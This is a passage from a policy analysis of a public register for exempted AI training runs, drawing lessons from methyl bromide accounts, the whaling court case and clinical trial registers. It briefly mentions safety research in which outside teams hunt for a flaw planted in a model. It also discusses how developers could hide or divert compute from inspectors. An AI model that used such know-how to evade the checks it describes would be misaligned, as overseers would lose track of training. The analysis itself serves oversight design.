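
The third option has almost no verification value, because outsiders could see that a run was taking place but could not tell whether it had grown too large. It would also hide how generous the authority had been, since an exemption for twice the limit would look the same as one for a thousand times the limit.

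A band works well only if the true ceiling is near the top of it. Bands are also hard to add up. If three entries for the same site each give 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, the combined allowance could be anywhere from 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵, and outsiders could not tell whether the site had enough chips for all three runs. Bands do prevent disputes over small overruns, but outsiders could not detect those anyway.

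The exact compute total reveals the most, though less than it might seem, because rivals who know the site, chips and dates can already calculate the largest run that is physically possible. The exact total would also let them estimate how much training data the developer used. For many language models, pre-training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. If a developer released a model with 200 billion parameters and rivals knew that it had taken 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, they could calculate that it was trained on about 7 trillion tokens. A compute ceiling would give them only an upper limit on the number of tokens, because the run may use less compute than the ceiling allows.

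An authority can reduce the leakage further by granting ceilings in round numbers. A developer that plans to use 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would receive a published ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP. Rivals would not learn the planned figure, and the developer would gain at most 19 per cent of extra room, far too little for outsiders to detect. The published ceiling must be the legally binding one, because if the confidential file contained a different ceiling, outsiders would be checking the run against a limit that did not bind the developer.

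## Compute used: yearly accounts for exempted ozone-depleting chemicals

Outsiders who know only a run's compute ceiling cannot tell how much compute it used. Governments report both the limit and the actual amount for some exemptions under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. One of these chemicals is methyl bromide, a toxic gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it from 1 January 2005, and developing countries from 2015, but the treaty allows exemptions for "critical uses". A country that asks for one has to account for its methyl bromide, in tonnes, every year.

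### From a request to a number of tonnes

Under *Decision IX/6*, a ruling by the treaty's member states published by the UN Environment Programme, a use is critical only if losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and users have no feasible substitute. Even then, a country may make or import new gas only if the gas is "not available in sufficient quantity and quality from existing stocks".

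Growers apply to their own government, which combines their applications into a national request. A committee of experts reviews the request, asks the government questions, and recommends the full amount or less. Under review rules published by UNEP, the committee must record the request as "unable to assess" if the government has not supplied enough information, and must explain what is missing. The member states then decide at their annual meeting how many tonnes the country may use and how many of those it may newly produce or import. In the United States, a round takes three years, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's page *Methyl Bromide*.

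The member states approved about 16,050 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2005. For 2025 they received a single request, from Canada, for 2.85 tonnes to treat a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. The figures come from *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), a report by the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which includes the expert committee.

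### The yearly form

UNEP's *Reporting accounting framework for critical uses of methyl bromide* is a single table with one row for each year. The government enters the amount allowed, produced, imported, used, exported and destroyed. It adds the year's new gas to the opening stock, subtracts what was used, exported or destroyed, and carries the remainder forward to the next year. Under UNEP's *Decision XVI/6*, a government must submit the form with its next request for an allowance.

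The United States was by far the largest user. The first four columns of figures below come from TEAP's *Evaluations of 2009 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Matters* (2009). The last column, from the EPA, shows how much methyl bromide American companies still held from before the ban. All figures are in tonnes.

| Year | Allowed | Newly produced or imported | Used | New gas left over | Older stock at year end |
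|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 7,613 | 7,170 | 443 | 9,974 |
| 2006 | 8,082 | 6,924 | 6,425 | 499 | 7,941 |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 4,314 | 4,269 | 45 | 6,458 |
| 2008 | 5,336 | 3,036 | 4,083 | 269 | 4,271 |

At the end of every year, the older stock was larger than the next year's entire allowance, yet the United States kept asking to produce more. TEAP pointed out that the US government had predicted in 2006 that the stock for soil treatment would run out by 2009, but most of it was still there.

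The form alone did not reveal this. Under its footnotes, countries report stocks from before 2005 only "where possible", and the United States left its opening stock for 2005 blank. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, spent two years requesting the figures under the Freedom of Information Act before the EPA released them in September 2006. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Has Been Stockpiling Banned Pesticide*, the release came after chemical companies dropped lawsuits to keep the data private. Other governments first had the American stock figures at that autumn's meeting.

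Publishing the stock figures did not settle how much of the stock could replace new production. The EPA argued that farmers needed a cushion in case production failed. Its *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2010) started from the 4,271 tonnes left at the end of 2008, subtracted the 1,207 that companies sold in 2009, and set aside 2,036 as a buffer for a 15-week interruption, which left 1,028 tonnes "available" to replace new production. Critics replied that the buffer was not a real reserve, because companies could sell the gas to anyone. The expert committee stayed out of the dispute and left any deduction for stocks to the member states. The older stock shrank to 158 tonnes by the end of 2014, but it was already falling by about 20 per cent a year when the figures came out, so publication may have had little effect on the decline.

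The "used" column also changed its meaning. From 2005 to 2007 it equals the new gas minus what was left over, so it must exclude gas from older stocks. In 2008 it is larger than the amount of new gas, so it must include some gas from older stocks. For 2006, the US government first reported use of 7,168 tonnes, including 784 from older stocks, according to TEAP's *Evaluations of 2007 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Matters* (2007). Two years later the figure was 6,425 tonnes, which reduced reported use from 89 to 80 per cent of the country's allowance. A register would therefore need the same counting rule for the final figure as for the ceiling.

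Countries also tend to stop submitting accounts when they stop asking for exemptions. TEAP does not know what happened to the stocks that former applicants declared, and suspects that about 1,000 tonnes remain unreported worldwide. An authority should therefore require a final compute figure for every exempted run, whether or not the developer applies again.

### An exemption without a limit

The treaty's second exemption for methyl bromide covers killing pests in goods that cross borders, such as logs and grain. The member states set no limit on this quarantine and pre-shipment use and leave it out of the totals they control. TEAP (2025) reported that this use rose by about 2,000 tonnes in 2024, or 25 per cent, to roughly 10,000 tonnes. The member states approved less than 4 tonnes for critical uses for 2024.

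Some of the quarantine use is unavoidable, but TEAP considers that alternatives exist, including for most pre-shipment treatments. It also planned to review whether some soil treatments before planting qualify as quarantine. Users have a reason to choose a label without a limit over one that has a limit. The draft treaty's carveouts for whole kinds of activity could create the same incentive unless every run under them has its own limit and its own account.

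### How air samples contradicted the reports

All these accounts rely on what governments declare. For another chemical, CFC-11, scientists could check the declarations against measurements of the air. Factories once used CFC-11 to make insulating foam, and governments had reported almost no production since 2006. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka and colleagues (2018) showed that its concentration in the air was falling only about half as fast after 2012 as before. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Changes in air circulation might account for up to half of that rise, but old foam and refrigerators could not explain the rest, which suggested that someone was making CFC-11 again.

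Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace the source of the gas. Emissions from eastern mainland China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The study could not locate the rest because much of the world has no monitoring close enough to trace regional emissions.

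Such disagreements are not unusual. According to UNEP's *TEAP reports*, the member states have asked for further analysis of a gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, an industrial by-product.

Air sampling works because all CFC-11 ends up in the same atmosphere and no government controls the readings. The nearest equivalent for computing is the world's stock of AI chips, since every large run needs them, but a global balance of chip-hours would be far too coarse. If all sites were as efficient as Abilene, Epoch AI's figures would imply about 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide. At 50 per cent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, those chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 60 days. Alder's ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP is 0.005 per cent of that. An excess as large as the one detected in CFC-11, a quarter of the total, would be 5,000 times the ceiling.

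The electricity meter at a known site is a better substitute. The utility company owns it, so the developer cannot easily alter the reading, and nearly every operation on the site's chips adds to it. But a meter cannot reveal an undeclared site, and atmospheric measurements are most useful for finding undeclared sources. Detection would also need to be faster than it was for CFC-11. The rise in CFC-11 emissions was published six years after it began, and an illegal training run would have produced its model long before then.

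### Why a run needs a final figure

If an entry gives only a ceiling, nobody claims in public that the run stayed under it. Alder could use 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without making a false statement, and outsiders would probably not notice, because a 30 per cent excess is within the error of their estimates. If the entry also had to give a final figure, Alder would have to either admit the overrun or publish a number that its own engineers know is wrong, though outside estimates would be no more accurate.

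Requiring a final figure also makes it harder to divert exempted compute to another model. Suppose that Alder's medical model takes only 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Alder spends the other 8 × 10²⁴ on a general-purpose model. Total electricity use would be about 9 gigawatt-hours, which is what outsiders would expect from a run that reached the ceiling. If Alder has to publish a final figure, it must either declare 2 × 10²⁴, which leaves about 7 gigawatt-hours unexplained, or declare 10²⁵, which its staff know is five times what the medical model took.

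The final compute figure should be due soon after the run ends, and thirty days should be enough because the developer already has to keep a running total to avoid exceeding its ceiling. Methyl bromide accounts are due by 1 February for the previous year. On that schedule, Alder's figure for a run that ended on 29 April 2028 would arrive about nine months later.

### Totals by developer and country

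Methyl bromide accounts also show how exemptions are distributed among countries, which no single request would have shown. The American share of all approved critical uses in developed countries rose from 60 per cent in 2005 to 81 per cent in 2009, as other countries gave up the gas faster.

Totals of compute can reveal a run that a developer has split across several exemptions. Suppose that a register contains these four invented runs, each with a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP:

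| Run | Holder | Parent company | Country | Compute used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder Diagnostics | Alder Group | A | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | Alder Imaging | Alder Group | A | 10²⁵ |
| 3 | Cedar Health | Alder Group | B | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 | Birch Weather | Birch | B | 4 × 10²⁴ |

Every run is within its ceiling, and the totals of 1.9 × 10²⁵ for country A and 1.3 × 10²⁵ for country B look unremarkable. Alder Group, however, has used 2.8 × 10²⁵, nearly three times the most any authority approved for one run. Its three runs may be separate projects. But if run 2 started from the parameters of run 1, and run 3 from those of run 2, training the last model took all 2.8 × 10²⁵.

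The register should therefore add up the compute used along each chain of models, as the methyl bromide form carries one year's closing stock into the next. The chain should include models from before the halt, since they resemble the older gas that the United States left out of its first account. If Alder begins with an open model that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and adds 10²⁵ FLOP, the published total should be 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Country totals are more useful for judging authorities because they show which government grants the most compute and whether its share is growing.

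### Unused allowance

American permits to produce methyl bromide expire at the end of the year. If companies have new gas left over, the EPA subtracts an equal amount from the next year's production, so that nobody can use the exemption to build up a stock.

Training exemptions should expire in the same way. If unused FLOP carried over, a developer that used 60 per cent of each of four 10²⁵ exemptions could save 1.6 × 10²⁵ for a later, more efficient run that no authority had considered. Expiry gives a developer a reason to use up its allowance in the final week, but this does little harm if the authority set the ceiling properly, since the developer was entitled to the whole amount. A developer that needs more time can apply for a new exemption, with a new entry in the register.

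### The inspector's confirmation

The final compute figure is the developer's own claim, and even honest accounts contain mistakes. The EPA first put the older American stock at 7,671 tonnes for the end of 2006, then added 270 tonnes after late data arrived. The reported figures for CFC-11 were wrong by thousands of tonnes a year, and readers could not have detected the error from the figures alone.

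An inspector can compare the figure with the site's meter and the training logs. The register should record the result in a separate field so that readers can tell checked figures from those the authority copied from the developer. Otherwise, an authority could publish unchecked figures indefinitely without anyone noticing.

The field should give the date, the inspector's country and one of four results: not yet checked, confirmed, corrected, or unable to confirm. "Unable to confirm" is modelled on the methyl bromide committee's "unable to assess", and should likewise come with a statement of what was missing. Without this option, an inspector whom the developer had refused access would have to either publish nothing or accuse the developer. Where inspectors from rival states visit the same site, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each should publish a result. Disagreement would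 be strong evidence that something needed explaining, and a joint confirmation would be hard to dismiss as a favour to one side.

### An exact figure or "within ceiling"

The least revealing entry would record only an inspector's finding that the run stayed within its ceiling. This is enough to answer the main question and leaks almost nothing. But the entry would still be accurate in the example above, where Alder hid a second model. Outsiders would also have to calculate totals from the ceilings, which overstate the compute used.

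An exact compute figure supports all these checks, but rivals could also use it to estimate the amount of training data and, by comparing it with test scores, to judge the developer's efficiency. The data estimate is much less reliable if the figure covers all the work. In the earlier breakdown of Alder's project, a rival who treated the full count as one training run would overestimate the data by a factor of 2.3.

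The chemical companies' lawsuits show that businesses may fight even over national totals. One reason may be that the United States had only one producer of methyl bromide, Chemtura, so the national production figure was effectively Chemtura's own. If a country had only one exempted developer, publishing only national totals would likewise reveal that developer's compute use.

The best compromise is to publish the compute used, rounded up to the next tenth of the ceiling. A run of 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP under a ceiling of 10²⁵ would appear as 9 × 10²⁴. Outsiders lose nothing useful, because their own estimates are far less precise, and rivals cannot closely compare two developers' efficiency. The exact number would stay in the confidential file for the inspector to check. If the run exceeded its ceiling, the register should publish the exact figure, because the size of a breach matters more than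 the developer's secrecy.

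## Purpose of the run: permits for scientific whaling

A developer that trains a general-purpose model under a medical exemption would only have to lie about the run's purpose, which metering electricity cannot verify. The ban on commercial whaling has the same problem because it exempts whaling for research. Japan killed about 10,700 whales in the Antarctic under that exemption between 1987 and 2014. In 2014, a court compared Japan's stated aims with what it had done.

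### The moratorium and its exemption

The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling created the International Whaling Commission, in which each member government has one vote. The detailed rules are in a Schedule, which the commission can amend by a three-quarters majority. An amendment does not bind a government that objects in time. In 1982 the commission set the limit for commercial catches at zero, from the 1985–86 season on the high seas and the 1986 season on the coasts. Japan objected but withdrew its objection in 1986, so the moratorium applied to it after the 1986–87 season.

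Article VIII of the convention lets any member government give its nationals a "special permit" to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government decides how many whales the permit covers without needing anyone's approval, but it must report each permit to the commission at once. The permit holder should process the whales as far as practicable and may sell the meat.

Paragraph 30 of the Schedule, which the commission adopted in 1979, requires governments to submit proposed permits before issuing them, early enough for the commission's Scientific Committee to comment. According to the text reproduced by the Marine Mammal Commission, an American government agency, a proposed permit should explain four things:

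- what the research aims to find out
- how many whales the permit holder will kill, and their sex, size and stock
- how foreign scientists can take part
- how the catch might affect the survival of the stock.

The committee cannot block a permit. When its members disagree, it generally does not adopt the majority's view.

Governments used the exemption much more after the moratorium began. The conservation group WWF counts 840 whales that Japan killed under special permits in the 31 years before the moratorium, or about 27 a year (*IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*). The commission's list, *Total catches since 1986*, shows an average of more than 400 a season in the Antarctic alone from 1987–88 to 2007–08.

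### Japan's research programmes

Japan began its Antarctic research programme, JARPA, in the first season after the moratorium bound it. Over the programme's 18 years, whalers killed more than 6,700 minke whales. In 2005 Japan replaced it with JARPA II, which raised the yearly target for minke whales from 400 to 850 and added 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The Japanese government issued the permits to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a foundation it subsidised and supervised, so it was hardly independent of the permit holder.

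Japan's research plan for JARPA II had four objectives: to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model competition among whale species, track changes in the structure of whale stocks, and improve the management of minke stocks. The plan had no end date.

Australia sued Japan in May 2010, arguing that the research was a guise for commercial whaling. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives, so it did not have to decide what Japan really wanted. The judges reasoned that a government may have several motives, but that the research alone must justify the number of whales killed. Without defining science, they accepted that JARPA II was broadly scientific research, then examined whether it killed whales *for the purposes of* that research.

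### How the Court tested the purpose

Japan said its new objectives, ecosystem research and competition between species, required the larger catch. The Court compared the research plans for the two programmes and found that their aims, subjects and methods overlapped considerably. Japan had also started JARPA II before the Scientific Committee had finished reviewing JARPA.

The most revealing evidence was Japan's own calculation of how many whales it needed. The answer depended on how small a change the researchers wanted to detect and how soon. Japan's plan contained figures for detecting a fall in the share of mature female minke whales that were pregnant. If the share started at 90 per cent, researchers would need to kill this many whales each year:

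| Yearly fall to detect | Within 6 years | Within 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5 per cent | 663 | 87 |
| 2 per cent | 348 | 45 |

Japan chose a six-year period and a fall of between 1 and 1.5 per cent, which gave a range of sample sizes that included 850 minke whales. It did much the same for other measurements and explained almost none of its choices. During the hearings it gave one reason for the six-year period, withdrew it and gave another, and its own expert witness called the period "arbitrary". For fin whales and humpbacks, Japan chose a 12-year period and a catch of 50 each, although its own calculations showed it needed at least 131 of each to detect one of the main trends. Australia argued that Japan had decided on about 850 minke whales first and worked backwards, and the judges thought the lack of explanation supported this.

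The actual catch then fell far short of the plan. These are the totals for the first seven seasons, from 2005–06 to 2011–12:

| Species | Planned | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | 5,950 | about 3,500 |
| Fin | 270 | 18 |
| Humpback | 250 | 0 |

Japan attributed its small catches to a fire on its main ship, ramming by activists, the ship's inability to haul large fin whales aboard, and a request from the commission's chair to spare humpbacks. The Court found it plausible that sabotage had reduced some catches, but the minke catch had already fallen to 505 and 551 in the two seasons before the sabotage that Japan described. Japan also said that smaller catches could still produce useful results if the research took longer or was less precise. This damaged its case because it implied that Japan had never needed 850 whales. The programme was also meant to study competition among three species,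 but it took almost all its samples from one.

Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers after killing about 3,600 minke whales. The papers used data from nine of the animals and did not concern the programme's objectives. This small output was weaker evidence than the catch figures, because Japan expected its main results only after six or 12 years, and only the six-year phase was over by then. The judges also said that a research programme should have had a time frame with intermediate targets.

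On 31 March 2014 the Court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits did not qualify for the exemption. Japan had therefore breached the moratorium in each year since 2005 that it had issued them, and the Court ordered it to revoke them. But the Court also found, by 13 votes to 3, that Japan had complied with paragraph 30, because it had submitted its plan on time and included every required item. An authority can therefore fill in every field correctly even when the programme it describes is unlawful.

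Some of the evidence came from outside the commission's published records. The judges could question Japan directly and hear expert witnesses. They also cited a remark to a Japanese parliamentary committee by the head of the Fisheries Agency, who said that the programme was needed for "a stable supply of minke whale meat". But Australia had learned what to ask about from the plan and catch figures.

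### What publication had failed to do

Governments and campaigners had known about Japan's research whaling for more than 20 years before Australia sued. The commission passed about 25 non-binding resolutions calling on Japan to reconsider its programmes. Sixty-three participants in the Scientific Committee refused in 2005 to review the plan for JARPA II until the committee had assessed the results of JARPA, but Japan issued the permits anyway.

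Japan's side denies that this was science in name only. The Institute of Cetacean Research's *Scientific contribution from JARPA/JARPAII/NEWREP-A* (2017) notes that the Scientific Committee reviewed JARPA at workshops in 1997 and 2006. Japan also told the Court that in 2010 the committee had accepted an estimate of the minke whale's natural death rate based on JARPA data. The Court did not rule on the value of that work.

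The Court could hear the case because both countries had accepted its authority to settle such disputes, Australia in 2002 and Japan in July 2007. Otherwise, critics could still have pointed to the gap between the target of 850 whales and the 103 caught in the last season before the hearings, but the Court could not have ruled on it. A register of training runs likewise needs someone who can demand an explanation and revoke an exemption. Outsiders can supply the evidence, but in the draft treaty only the United States and China have a veto over carveouts.

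Even a court ruling had limited effect, because it cancelled one programme but left Japan free to design another. Japan caught no whales in the Antarctic in 2014–15, then killed between 333 and 335 minke whales there in each of the next four seasons under a new programme, according to *Total catches since 1986*. These catches were about 60 per cent below the old target but larger than in any of the four seasons before the ruling. Japan has since left the commission and now hunts whales commercially, according to *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by the campaign group EIA.

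### The fields that made the case provable

The label "scientific research" was almost useless for verifying a whaling programme's purpose, because a commercial whaler who wanted a permit would have used the same words as a biologist. The judges accepted the label but still ruled against the programme.

Outsiders found problems with Japan's whaling program by checking three of its more specific claims. Japan had named three species in its objectives, and outsiders could see that it was hardly catching two of them. Experts could recalculate the figures it used to justify the number of whales it planned to catch. Anyone could count the papers it published and compare them with the results it had promised. None of these checks required outsiders to know what Japanese officials were thinking.

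The International Whaling Commission now asks applicants to justify their research more explicitly. Its *Process for the Review of Special Permit Proposals and Research Results* (2012), a revision of rules from 2008, tells them to quantify their objectives where possible and to estimate whether the sample is large enough to detect the effect they seek. They must also explain why non-lethal methods or existing data would not be enough, and set a timetable with intermediate targets. The question about alternatives matters because Japan could not produce any study of whether it could have met its objectives by killing fewer whales. The equivalent question for a training run is why a smaller run or an existing model would not be enough.

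### A closed list of purposes

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues names safety tests, vehicles and medicine as possible carveouts and lets the Director-General approve others. These are labels like "scientific research", and the power to approve others lets the authority invent a new one for a favoured applicant. A register should instead use a closed list of categories. The authority could add a category only if it published the change before granting any exemption under it.

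Each entry would then need two sentences besides the category. One would state the objective and a result that someone other than the developer will check by a given date. The other would explain why the run has to be so large. These invented examples all concern runs with a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, and weather is an example of a category that the authority might add:

| Category | Objective and promised result | Reason for the quantity |
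|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Outside teams will try to find a flaw planted in the model and publish their results by March 2029. | The teams found every flaw planted in models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. |
| Vehicles | The model will steer and brake lorries using camera and radar data, and a road agency will publish its record on a fixed route by June 2029. | A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needed human help every 90 km, and the agency requires 500 km. |
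| Medicine | The model will detect 12 named cancers in medical scans, and two public hospitals will publish its miss rate by April 2029. | A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP missed 9 per cent of cancers, and two doctors reading together miss 7 per cent. |
| Weather | The model will forecast rainfall ten days ahead, and a national weather service will compare its forecasts with measurements throughout 2029. | A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP was reliable for only seven days. |

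Suppose the medical example is Alder's. Its earlier models missed 12 per cent of cancers when trained with 10²³ FLOP and 9 per cent with 10²⁴, so a tenfold increase in compute cut the misses by a quarter. If the trend continues, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP will miss about 6.8 per cent, just under the 7 per cent that the doctors miss. An expert can check this reasoning without seeing any of Alder's code. The trend may not continue, so falling short of the target would be only weak evidence of abuse. But if Alder released a model that wrote software and never sent a cancer-detection model to the hospitals, outsiders could show that it had not done what the entry described.

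The choice of target can inflate the request, as the choice of period did for Japan. If Alder aimed to miss only 5 per cent of cancers, it would need about 10²⁶ FLOP on the same trend, ten times as much. The target should therefore come from a source outside the developer, such as the doctors' performance or a regulator's standard, and the entry should identify that source.

### When a narrow purpose produces a general model

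A large training run may give a model general abilities whatever the run's stated purpose. This is a serious objection, because a medical project uses the same kind of computation as any other and a model's abilities are hard to predict before training. A company that sincerely wants to build a medical assistant that can discuss cases in ordinary language might train it on vast amounts of general text and end up with a general-purpose model.

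A well-written objective helps with part of the problem by specifying what the model takes in and produces. If a model takes in scans and produces a list of suspected cancers, for example, the developer has no need for general text, and a model trained only on scans would have little chance to learn to write software. Inspectors can check the training data, and outsiders can check whether the released product accepts anything other than scans. If a purpose requires broad training data, the authority should judge the run as general-purpose, even if its intended users are doctors.

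For this reason a category should never make approval easier. The presumption of approval that the draft treaty allows for some carveouts would reward developers for choosing the right label. A more useful provision limits runs above 10²² FLOP to methods on the technical body's approved list, so a developer could not use a medical exemption as cover for testing a new way to train general models. Outsiders could not check which methods a run used, but the register could record that an inspector had done so.

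Safety research is the hardest category because a safety institute may need a generally capable model, even a dangerous one, so general abilities would not contradict its entry. The institute's explanation of why existing models are not enough therefore matters most, especially as dozens of models above the treaty's limit already exist. An institute that wants to study how a capable model behaves could usually start with one of those. An experiment that needs control over the training itself, like the planted flaw in the table, would be a stronger case for a new run.

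The authority should not have to prove that a developer secretly wanted a general model. The Court held that any whaling outside the research exemption is subject to the moratorium, apart from subsistence hunting by indigenous peoples, so it never had to decide whether JARPA II was commercial. Under the draft treaty, officials similarly assume that any unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence. An exemption could likewise cover a run only if the stated objective justifies the run as the developer carried it out. The rule also needs to cover later changes to the model. The treaty's cap on post-training is only 1 per cent of Alder's ceiling, but even that might be enough to adapt its model to another use, so any use outside the stated purpose should require a new exemption.

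### How much a purpose reveals

A category such as "medicine" in an entry for Alder Diagnostics reveals almost nothing that rivals could not guess from the developer's name, but it also gives outsiders little to test. A full research plan would be far more useful to both groups. It could include the model's design, the sources of its data and the approaches that had failed, so rivals could copy the successes and avoid the failures.

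The two sentences fall between these extremes, but they would still tell competitors which cancers Alder is working on and when it expects results. Competitors would also learn that its earlier model, trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, missed 9 per cent of cancers, which indicates how efficient its methods are. Rounding both figures, as with the final compute figure, would make the comparison less precise. The disclosure still seems justified, because the halt binds competitors too and no other field lets outsiders question what the compute was for.

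The whaling commission lets applicants request confidentiality when they submit a proposal, but the proposal becomes public after the review. A register could similarly keep applications secret and publish the two sentences when the authority grants the exemption, before training begins. If the authority published them later, the developer could rewrite its objective to fit whatever it had trained.

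Safety research sometimes needs more secrecy. Publishing details of a planted flaw would spoil the test, and a detailed description of an experiment on biological weapons might help someone build one. In those cases the entry could describe the objective in general terms and include a cryptographic fingerprint of the full text. The authority would release that text once it was safe, and anyone could then check that nobody had altered it since the exemption began.

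## Dates and changes: clinical trial registers

Alder has promised to publish a miss rate by April 2029. That promise is useful to outsiders only if they can tell whether the date has passed and whether anyone has reworded the promise. Medical researchers have addressed the same problem since about 2000 with public registers of clinical trials, which are experiments that test treatments on volunteers.

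### Registration before the first patient

If a company runs ten trials of a drug and publishes only the three that went well, doctors who read those three will overrate the drug. The same can happen within one trial if researchers measure 20 outcomes, such as blood pressure or deaths, and report only the two that improved. According to Krleža-Jerić (2005), in *Clinical Trial Registration*, the issue became urgent in 2004, when it emerged that data on the harm certain antidepressants did to children had not been disclosed. New York's attorney general took legal action against the drug company GlaxoSmithKline.

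In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the editors of *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its member journals would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) applied this rule to trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005, but exempted early trials that mainly study toxicity or how the body handles a drug.

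Researchers who can wait for their data before registering a trial can list only the outcomes that improved, or leave a failed trial unregistered. The journal editors who required registration had no legal power over drug companies, but the companies wanted to publish their trials in those journals. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) found in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* that registrations rose sharply in the summer of 2005.

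### How the minimum was settled

In April 2005 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together journal editors, drug companies, researchers and the two main registers, and they drew up a minimum of 20 items for each trial. Krleža-Jerić counts one identification number, nine administrative items and ten that describe the trial itself. The WHO list has since grown to 24:

| Subject | Items |
|---|---|
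| Identity | Register and trial number, registration date, other numbers, public title, scientific title |
| Responsibility | Funders, main sponsor, other sponsors, public contact, scientific contact, ethics review |
| Design | Countries, medical condition, treatments compared, who may take part, study type, sample size |
| Timing | First enrolment, recruitment status, completion date |
| Outcomes | Primary outcomes, key secondary outcomes, summary of results, plan for sharing patient data |

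The drug industry accepted 15 of the original 20 items. It argued that the other five, which were the scientific title, the treatment, the sample size, the primary outcome and the key secondary outcomes, were often commercially sensitive. For some trials, companies proposed to put these five in escrow, where journal editors or the WHO could see them but the public could not, at least for a time.

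Krleža-Jerić tested the proposal by writing an entry for an imaginary breast cancer trial without the five items. The entry showed the condition and who could take part, but not which treatment the researchers were testing or how they would judge it. She also asked who would decide that an item was sensitive, and for how long. She was not neutral, since she had helped to write a rival, more demanding standard, the Ottawa Statement. In a reply also titled *Clinical Trials Registration*, Rockhold and Krall (2006), both of GlaxoSmithKline, denied that companies were reluctant to disclose and pointed to their company's public register of more than 2,000 records.

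The WHO ended the dispute on 19 May 2006 by ruling out delayed disclosure for any of the 20 items, according to *No delayed disclosure for registration of clinical trials* (Bulletin of the World Health Organization, 2006). The WHO considered immediate disclosure the only way to ensure transparency and meet researchers' ethical duties to volunteers. The duty to volunteers doesn't apply to AI training runs, which have no volunteer subjects. But an authority that wants to withhold a field from an AI register can use Krleža-Jerić's test, deleting the field from a sample entry and checking whether a reader could still recognise a violation.

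The 2006 list in *How will the platform work?* included a start date and a status but no completion date, so readers could not tell from it when to expect results. *Opinions on registering trial details* shows that the Ottawa Group had asked for the dates when recruitment and follow-up ended, and for any extensions. The WHO later added the completion date.

Some companies met the early requirements in form only, for example by writing "investigational drug" where US law required them to name the treatment. The journal editors threatened to reject entries with blank or uninformative fields, and the share of industry entries with vague drug names fell from 10 to 2 per cent between May and October 2005. But companies still left the primary outcome blank for 24 per cent of the 2,670 studies they registered in those months. A register of training runs should not publish an entry, and the exemption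 should not take effect, until every required field has a usable answer.

### What happened to the registered outcomes

In a paper published in 2009, researchers compared the registered and reported outcomes of 323 randomised trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology that had appeared in leading journals in 2008. Only 147 were adequately registered, meaning before the trial ended and with a clearly stated primary outcome. Another 89 were not registered at all, and 45 were registered only after the trial ended.

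Among the 147, the published outcome differed from the registered one in 46, or 31 per cent. The reviewers could judge the effect of the change in 23 of these, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result. The sample is small, but honest mistakes would not be expected to lean so heavily in one direction. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a later study of journals in gastroenterology and liver disease, found the same problem, with major differences in 76 of 285 trials. The most common, in 32 trials, was a change in when the researchers measured the outcome.

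In the *COMPare* project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of 2015, as they came out. For each trial they used a detailed plan written before it began or, if there was none, the last version of the register entry from before the start. They counted a changed outcome as correct if the published article disclosed the change.

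Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87 per cent) had discrepancies. The articles correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying that they were new. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every one they received. All five journals had endorsed the reporting standard that the articles broke. Discrepancies were so common that a single one is poor evidence of deliberate deception. Each trial took between one and seven hours to check, which would be manageable for a few dozen exempted runs but not for thousands.

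A register that shows only the latest version of an entry would have hidden some changes to trials' primary outcomes. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* covers 292 trials at German university medical centres. In 161 of them, researchers changed a primary outcome after the trial began. In 41 of the 161, the latest entry agreed with the published article, and only the older versions revealed the change. Most hidden changes were minor, but 13 trials had a major one.

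### Finding overdue results by date

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of certain trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register, within a year of the "primary completion date", the day of the last patient's final visit for measuring the primary outcome. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) used these dates to find overdue results. They downloaded the records of all 316,342 trials on the register in September 2019 and wrote a program to pick out those that the law covered and whose results were due.

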